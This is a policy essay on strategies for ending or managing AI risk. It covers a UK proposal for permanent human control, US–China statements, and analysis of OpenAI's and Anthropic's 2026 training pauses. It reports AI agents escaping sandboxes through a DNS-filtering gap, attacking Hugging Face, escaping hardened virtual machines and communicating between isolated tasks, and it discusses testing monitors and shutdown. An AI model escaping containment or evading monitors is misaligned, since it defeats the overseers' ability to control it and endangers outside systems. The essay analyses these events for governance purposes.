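Burnham made the clearest statement any government has made about the long run. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI may be close to improving itself without human direction, in ways that people can't fully understand or be sure of controlling. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

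- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In its Budget, the government allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but did not say how much of it the institute would get.

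The word "always" expresses an explicit view of the long run, which the mandates lack. It excludes any plan in which people eventually hand AI safety over to AI for good, including the last stage of some developers' plans for automated research. But the principle is compatible with two quite different policies. Governments could let developers build ever more capable systems and try to keep each one under control, which would mean managing the risk indefinitely. Or they could forbid any system that people could not control, which would come close to the halt that MIRI wants, with permanent enforcement. Standards and independent checks suggest the first policy, while drawing a line in the sand suggests the second. Burnham has not said which he would choose if a developer could not show that people would control its next model.

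That case may already have arrived. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes the institute's letter to Burnham as saying there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, added that there is no reliable evidence that today's techniques can keep more capable systems safe. The first guardrail therefore requires something that the government's own experts say nobody knows how to provide. This is a good reason to pursue the Compact and to ask what happens to new models until researchers find a method.

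Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Its cybersecurity bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain would thus place a firm duty on the likely victims of AI-assisted attacks before it places one on the companies whose models make those attacks easier.

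Britain has reasons to wait before legislating. A British law would do little about models trained in California or Hangzhou, and developers may stop offering a country early access if it acts alone. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. But under this approach, either country can delay British law by not agreeing.

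### What Washington and Beijing said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks included this.

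These accounts describe different promises. China's and Burnham's cover AI in general, while Bessent's covers only military decisions. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is still involved. Xi and President Biden made an earlier promise that was narrower but easier to interpret when they affirmed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

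Britain and China now both publicly favour permanent human control, and their similar wording gives negotiators a starting point. But the wording does not commit any of the three governments to a particular test, inspector or penalty.

### What permanent control would require

Keeping a promise that humans will always control AI requires someone to check that they do. The AI institutes are the obvious candidates, but their current mandates would not allow them to do it.

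They would first need a test for control. Burnham's first guardrail suggests that control has two parts, noticing that a system is going wrong and being able to stop it. Testers could measure both by secretly planting misbehaviour to see whether a developer's monitors catch it, then ordering a shutdown and timing it. These tests would be informative only if the developer did not know when to expect them, so the institute would need a legal right to run them. Even then, a model that could recognise a test might behave differently in a real emergency.

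Testers would also need access much earlier. They do most of their work shortly before or after a release, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal tests. Europe's strongest power, to withdraw a model from the market, would not have helped much there because it doesn't apply to unreleased models. Permanent control would have to cover training and internal use, where developers have the most to lose by letting outsiders in. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are a voluntary step in this direction.

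Speed may be the hardest requirement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, warns that AI-driven research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards, though it also gives reasons why progress might slow. If a thorough evaluation takes t weeks and a new generation of models appears every T weeks, the testers' report arrives

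t/T generations late

If an evaluation takes six weeks and a new generation of models arrives every twelve, the report is half a generation late, which is tolerable. If AI makes development four times as fast, a new generation arrives every three weeks and the report is two generations late. The institute would then have to finish in ten or eleven days to do as well as before. It could use AI to speed up its tests, but people would have to check that AI too. A legal minimum interval between generations, which Anthropic's chief executive has proposed in another form, would also help by giving the institute more time before the next generation arrives.

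Somebody would also need authority to stop a model that failed its tests. The UK and the US could give this power to their institutes or to a separate regulator. Developers may share less with testers who can stop their models, which favors a separate regulator. But that regulator would learn of the danger second-hand and act later, and the delay matters more the faster models improve.

Even small annual risks add up over a mandate with no end date. If an institute has a 2% chance each year of losing its money, its independence or its access to models, it has only a 36% chance of lasting 50 years without such a failure. A lapse need not be disastrous if others continue the work, and the international network could provide some of that backup. But its members would be testing models from the same few companies, so if those companies stopped cooperating, all the institutes that rely on voluntary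 access would be affected at once.

Finally, the checks would have to cover systems that no civilian institute has access to. NIST's centre leads unclassified tests of commercial systems and can support testing in classified settings, but its mandate gives it no authority to inspect the armed forces. Verifying a promise about military AI made in Shenzhen would require inspectors whom both sides trusted in their most secret buildings, or a way to verify compliance from outside. Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents after an earlier summit in September. Such a channel carries only what each government chooses to report. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet said it would accept outside control of its AI.

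## How the assumptions show in decisions, and what else explains them

Governments can promise permanent human control now and leave the burden of keeping that promise to their successors. The burden was more immediate for two AI developers in autumn 2026, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and Anthropic postponed its next model. If assumptions about how AI risk ends matter, they should affect decisions like these as well as essays about the long run.

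Such decisions also depend on things other than assumptions about AI risk. A company may slow down because it is short of chips, because it fears a lawsuit, or because it is ahead and wants a general slowdown to preserve its lead. It is also easy to find an assumption that fits a past decision, so each assumption's predictions should be written down before the decisions are examined.

### What each assumption predicts

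People who expect a decisive exit have to reach it before a catastrophe happens, so they have reason to withhold research that would make AI more capable, and to want the strongest systems held by a few people or by no one. People who expect to manage the risk indefinitely depend on everyone else learning to live with AI. They have reason to publish their failures so that others can avoid repeating them, and to release new capabilities widely but gradually so that defenders get practice.

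Pauses should also differ. On the way to an exit, a pause should last until somebody has solved the underlying problem, however long that takes. Under indefinite management, a pause is more like grounding a type of aircraft after a crash. It ends when engineers have fixed the fault, and people expect other faults to cause more pauses later.

If these assumptions guide decisions, those who believe in an exit would spend their money on whatever they think will bring it about, and ask legislators for a ban or something equally final. Managers would pay for permanent teams of monitors and testers, and ask for audits, incident reports and limits that legislators can revise. Many exits involve a step that nobody can undo, such as handing control to an AI. Managers would avoid all such steps, because their approach relies on being able to correct mistakes.

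A deferred exit is harder to detect, because people who leave it to others to end the risk will still manage it in the meantime. But it should still show in their preparations. Those counting on later AI systems would be building those systems and reserving computing power for safety research, while those counting on governments would be helping them acquire the necessary powers.

### How the organisations compare

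| Choice | MIRI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Buterin's d/acc | Government institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish or withhold | Keeps research private by default; argues in public | Publishes accounts of its incidents | Publishes risk reports; redacts what might speed up rivals | Funds open-source defences | Britain publishes findings; the US centre has stopped publishing some |
| Sharing capability | Existing AI only | A personal AGI for everyone | Sells its models widely; wants to keep chips from China | Defensive tools for everyone | Only the EU can restrict a model |
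| Length of a pause | Until development is safe | Four weeks in autumn 2026 | At least six weeks | One or two years, in an emergency | Only the EU can take a model off the market |
| Staff and money | Mostly communications and governance | An automated researcher, and monitoring | More than 100 staff moving to safety and security | Grants for defensive technology | Standing teams of testers |
| Laws | An international halt | Shared limits that can rise | Audits, waiting periods and power to block models | Liability, then a pause button | Mostly voluntary standards, outside the EU |
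| Steps nobody can undo | No superintelligence until it is safe | Would forgo superintelligence to keep human control | Its chief executive rejects surrendering free will to AI | Hopes people will merge with AI | Britain wants humans "always" in control |

MIRI's choices fit its strategy best, perhaps because it sells nothing and has no competitors to keep up with.

The clearest mismatch between OpenAI's strategy and its decisions is in how it shares capability. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) argued that the future is safer if many people hold power, and set the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. But the first goal on its list was the automated AI researcher planned for March 2028, which would help build its successors inside the company. That would widen the gap between what OpenAI has and what the public has had time to get used to, and a strategy that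 relies on society adapting step by step should keep that gap small.

Their answer is that people will not make enough progress on alignment without AI to help them, which is the reasoning behind a deferred exit. OpenAI seems to hold two assumptions, telling the public that AI risk will be managed indefinitely while its researchers work towards a more conclusive end to it.

Anthropic's statements about pausing are harder to reconcile. In January, Amodei called even a substantial slowdown of AI untenable. In June, according to Axios, the company called for a global pause. In September, Amodei asked developers to slow down but not stop, and in November he rejected a pause in the same essay that announced Anthropic's delay. He also wants the US government to be able to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026), which cites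 Bloomberg.

Most of this makes sense if "pause" has two meanings. Amodei rejects stopping the whole industry until somebody solves the problem, but accepts holding systems back for a time while people make them safer. Indefinite management predicts that combination. The January statement still doesn't fit, because it rules out slowing down, and neither does the June call, which asks for more than he now thinks possible.

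The American institute has said nothing about some of its test results, though it normally tests and reports. Its changes of director and its closeness to the White House explain this better than any view about how AI risk ends.

### The pauses of autumn 2026

The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's filtering of internet address look-ups. The agent used the gap to reach a public chatbot, even though the training already penalised escapes of this kind. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI abandoned that training run and said it would start a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned.

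OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, while ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company first had its strongest models attack the barriers around its new offline systems. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and communicate between isolated tasks.

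Anthropic's delay has a January date and a condition of satisfactory progress on alignment and security. The company has not said how much progress would be enough.

The decision to pause is weak evidence of which ending either company expects, and the condition for restarting is better evidence. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, remarked on 6 September that even people at the top of the industry were coming to agree on a slowdown, so people with quite different strategies already wanted the same thing. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose that after an escape like September's, 90% of companies that expect to manage the risk would pause, and so would 95% of those that expect an exit. A pause would then barely help an observer tell which kind of company it was. But suppose also that 80% of the first group would restart once they had repaired the sandbox, while only 20% of the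 second group would. An observer who began with even odds and saw a company restart on that condition should put the chance that it expects to manage the risk at about 80%.

Both restart conditions concern the next model rather than the danger as a whole, which is some evidence that the companies assume indefinite management. The conditions are also compatible with a deferred exit, because a company waiting for an automated alignment researcher would restart quickly too. The companies' defaults differ slightly. OpenAI's training stayed off until the company was confident, whereas Anthropic has named a month and would have to decide to wait longer. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the default is to keep waiting indefinitely.

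OpenAI also restarted training sooner than the essay by its chief scientist, Pachocki, might have led readers to expect. He had hoped for voluntary slowdowns until developers had common safety standards. No such standards existed on 23 October, and OpenAI proposed its own more than five weeks later. But he had objected to scaling at maximum speed, and a company can resume training at less than full speed.

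The reasons for the pauses may reflect the companies' different methods. OpenAI stopped after an escape, as a company that learns from its mistakes would. Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which is consistent with trying to set an example. But Anthropic had also reacted to incidents. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had escaped their test environments, 北京商报 reported. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training.

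Their requests for limits also look similar. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI's limits "can increase over time", and Amodei's proposed law would also let abilities grow only as safety improves. Either rule would apply the restart condition permanently, at each new level of ability, but only Amodei has explained who should enforce his.

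### Competition, revenue and the stock market

A company that is leading has a reason to want everybody to slow down. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed pacing in September, and that it was preparing to sell shares while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. But Altman and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, both welcomed the proposal. A slower leader is easier to catch, so a company in almost any position can support a general slowdown without giving up much.

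Both companies slowed down on their own, although doing so is more expensive. Competition helps explain why neither slowed down for long. In September, Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that he expected a company to lose some of that advantage if it paused alone for long.

OpenAI may also have needed the chips to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. At about the same time, Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. If serving customers earns more than training, a shortage of chips is a good reason to train less. The August figures count against this explanation, because most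 of the computing power that OpenAI took from Astra-class models went to work on other models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a shift of resources towards safety that month, though the figures don't show how much of the other work was for safety. OpenAI has published no comparable figures for September.

Anthropic's delay seems to have cost it little, judging by its share price, which rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But Nolan also reported rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption using AI. Investors might have been reacting to those rumours, to a lower risk of accidents, or to the prospect of Anthropic spending less on computing for a while. One morning's price isn't enough to tell which, and Amodei could not have known beforehand how the market would react.

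Most of the delay's cost will also come in the future, when the next model reaches customers later than it would have. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

The stock-market listing may have influenced the timing. Anthropic announced the delay in the month its shares began trading, after the first buyers had paid. However, pretraining was due to start in November, so the company would have had to decide around then anyway. In September, while still preparing to list, it had also promised outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). That would have been a risk for a company that cared only about selling its shares, because the evaluators' job includes reporting incidents.

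Employees also had influence. Siddiqui mentions resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers. According to Constantin, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had joined the calls for action in July. If a company pauses to keep its engineers, a belief about danger still explains the pause, though the engineers hold that belief and the company's leaders may not.

Pressure from Washington is a poor explanation. Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

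### Lawsuits

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit came too late to have caused any of OpenAI's pauses from July to September, but the company's lawyers could have anticipated a suit like it. A company that knows its agents escape looks negligent if it carries on unchanged. Fear of liability would therefore lead it to pause after public incidents and fix the particular fault, as OpenAI did.

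The same fear should also have made the company say less. Instead, its chief scientist published an essay on his doubts about scaling at maximum speed, which would be very useful to a plaintiff. OpenAI's detailed accounts of its own escapes would be nearly as useful.

Amodei also opposes using AI regulation to weaken liability, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that compliance alone should not protect companies. A company that asked for regulation mainly to avoid lawsuits would want the opposite. But his position has some appeal for a careful company, since he would hold developers responsible only when they fail to take reasonable care.

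Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, which creates a different danger for AI companies. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Companies worried about such a suit would act separately, avoid mentioning one another's plans and ask legislators to impose the limits. Amodei had already written that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for a narrow waiver, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

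A week after the suit, OpenAI paused alone, although Altman had recently been considering a joint pause. Pausing alone is consistent with legal caution, but an escape five days earlier is a simpler explanation. OpenAI had shown little legal caution in November, when it responded within hours to Amodei's essay by publicly asking its rivals to agree on limits. Antitrust risk is a better explanation for the companies pausing separately than for their decision to pause.

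### Telling a belief from an excuse

A rule is good evidence of a belief if whoever wrote it didn't yet know what following it would require. OpenAI's August slowdown on Astra followed from its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, so the company's reason predated the decision. In February, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, so its November delay rests on a judgement that Amodei explained when he announced the delay. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a judgement is sincere or merely convenient.

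His change of mind since January is consistent with a real belief, because the events he cited as reasons happened after he had called a slowdown untenable. But Anthropic's commercial position had also improved by September. Both the evidence and the company's interests gave him reason to change his mind, so it is impossible to tell from the change alone which of them led him to do so.

Decisions are most informative when a developer's assumptions and the other explanations would lead to different choices. January may provide such a case. If a rival releases a stronger model over the winter and Anthropic's security work falls behind schedule, delaying pretraining further would be expensive, so it would be hard to accuse the company of making excuses if it waited. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will need to know what progress the company required. Anthropic could settle this by giving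 its embedded evaluators the standard now and letting them publish their verdict on whether it was met.

Altman and Brockman wrote that every leading developer should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control. OpenAI would show beyond reasonable doubt that it believes this if it stopped at its first threshold while others went past. Stopping only when everyone else did would show that it values fair competition, but not much about how it thinks the danger ends.

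Guidance from regulators would also test the antitrust excuse. If regulators explained which agreements were lawful and the companies still made none, antitrust law would no longer explain the lack of agreements. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about AI opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### The cost of a mistaken assumption

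A sincere belief about how AI risk ends can still be wrong in two ways, and each mistake does a different kind of harm. The percentages in the table are invented chances of catastrophe.

| | An exit is within reach | No exit comes |
|---|---|---|
| The group stakes everything on an exit | The danger ends if the attempt succeeds: 10% | The group has neglected upkeep: 50% |
| The group only manages | It misses a chance to end the danger: 30% | Upkeep holds the risk down while the effort lasts: 30% |

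Let q be the chance that an exit is within reach. Call the two risks in the top row x and h, from left to right, and call the risk under management m. Staking everything on an exit is safer if

qx + (1 − q)h < m

which means that q must be greater than (h − m)/(h − x). With the figures in the table, the group should go all out for an exit only if it thinks the chance of one is above 50%. If better management cut m to 20%, it would need to be more than 75% sure. The better people are at managing the danger, the more confident they should be before they give it up for a decisive attempt.

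Dividing effort between the two strategies may be better than committing to either. Suppose a group that does so faces a 15% risk if there is an exit and 33% if there is none. If the two cases are equally likely, its overall risk is 24%, compared with 30% for either strategy alone. But this assumes that half the effort achieves most of the benefit, which MIRI's staff would dispute. A half-enforced halt might achieve almost nothing while still taking money from upkeep. If the two risks were 28% and 40%, dividing the effort would give an overall risk of 34%, which is worse than either strategy alone.

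The mistakes also differ in whether people can recover from them. A group that gives up hope of an exit can still start building safeguards late, if nothing terrible has happened yet. But a group that misses an exit may not get another chance. Once America's nuclear monopoly ended, for example, it was too late to keep the bomb out of national hands. The chance to halt AI may also be temporary, because better algorithms make a halt harder to enforce each year.

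MIRI risks the mistake in the top right of the table. It won't soften its message to help pass modest laws, so if no halt ever comes, it will have used little of its influence to support measures that could have reduced the risk in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic risk the mistake in the bottom left. In September 2026 the heads of both companies wanted to slow down, as did many of their employees, and Trump and Xi agreed to share information about the dangers. OpenAI used that moment to repair its sandbox, while MIRI would see such a moment as a rare chance to negotiate a halt. Trump's refusal to slow down suggests that the chance was smaller than it looked, but nobody tried to negotiate.

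### Choices that help either way

Some measures are worthwhile whichever assumption is right. Inspectors who can find out what a developer is training would be needed to enforce a halt, and would be just as useful for checking ordinary safeguards. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. But they can verify promises only at the companies that let them in, so some way of tracking chips elsewhere would also be needed.

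The ability to halt AI development is also useful under different assumptions about how the risk ends. MIRI has asked governments to build an off switch even if they are not ready to use it, and Amodei wants the American government to be able to order a temporary halt. Someone managing AI risk could use the switch to pause while problems are fixed, and a government that decided on a permanent halt would already have the means. The switch would need limits, because a government could also use it to punish a company for political reasons.

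Protecting model weights helps whether or not development halts, since a thief could keep developing a stolen model during a halt and could misuse it at any other time. Fixing old software also helps either way, since it would protect hospitals from ordinary criminals even if superintelligence never arrived. Developers could also write their restart conditions before the next pause, when they do not yet know how much they would lose by waiting.

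Other choices make sense under one assumption but could do harm under the other. Publishing the weights of a very capable model gives defenders everywhere a better tool, but it could make a later halt impossible to enforce. An automated AI researcher might find a lasting solution to alignment, or it might shorten the time available for every other safeguard. A developer unsure which ending to expect has good reason to put off steps like these for as long as it reasonably can, because waiting keeps both possibilities open.
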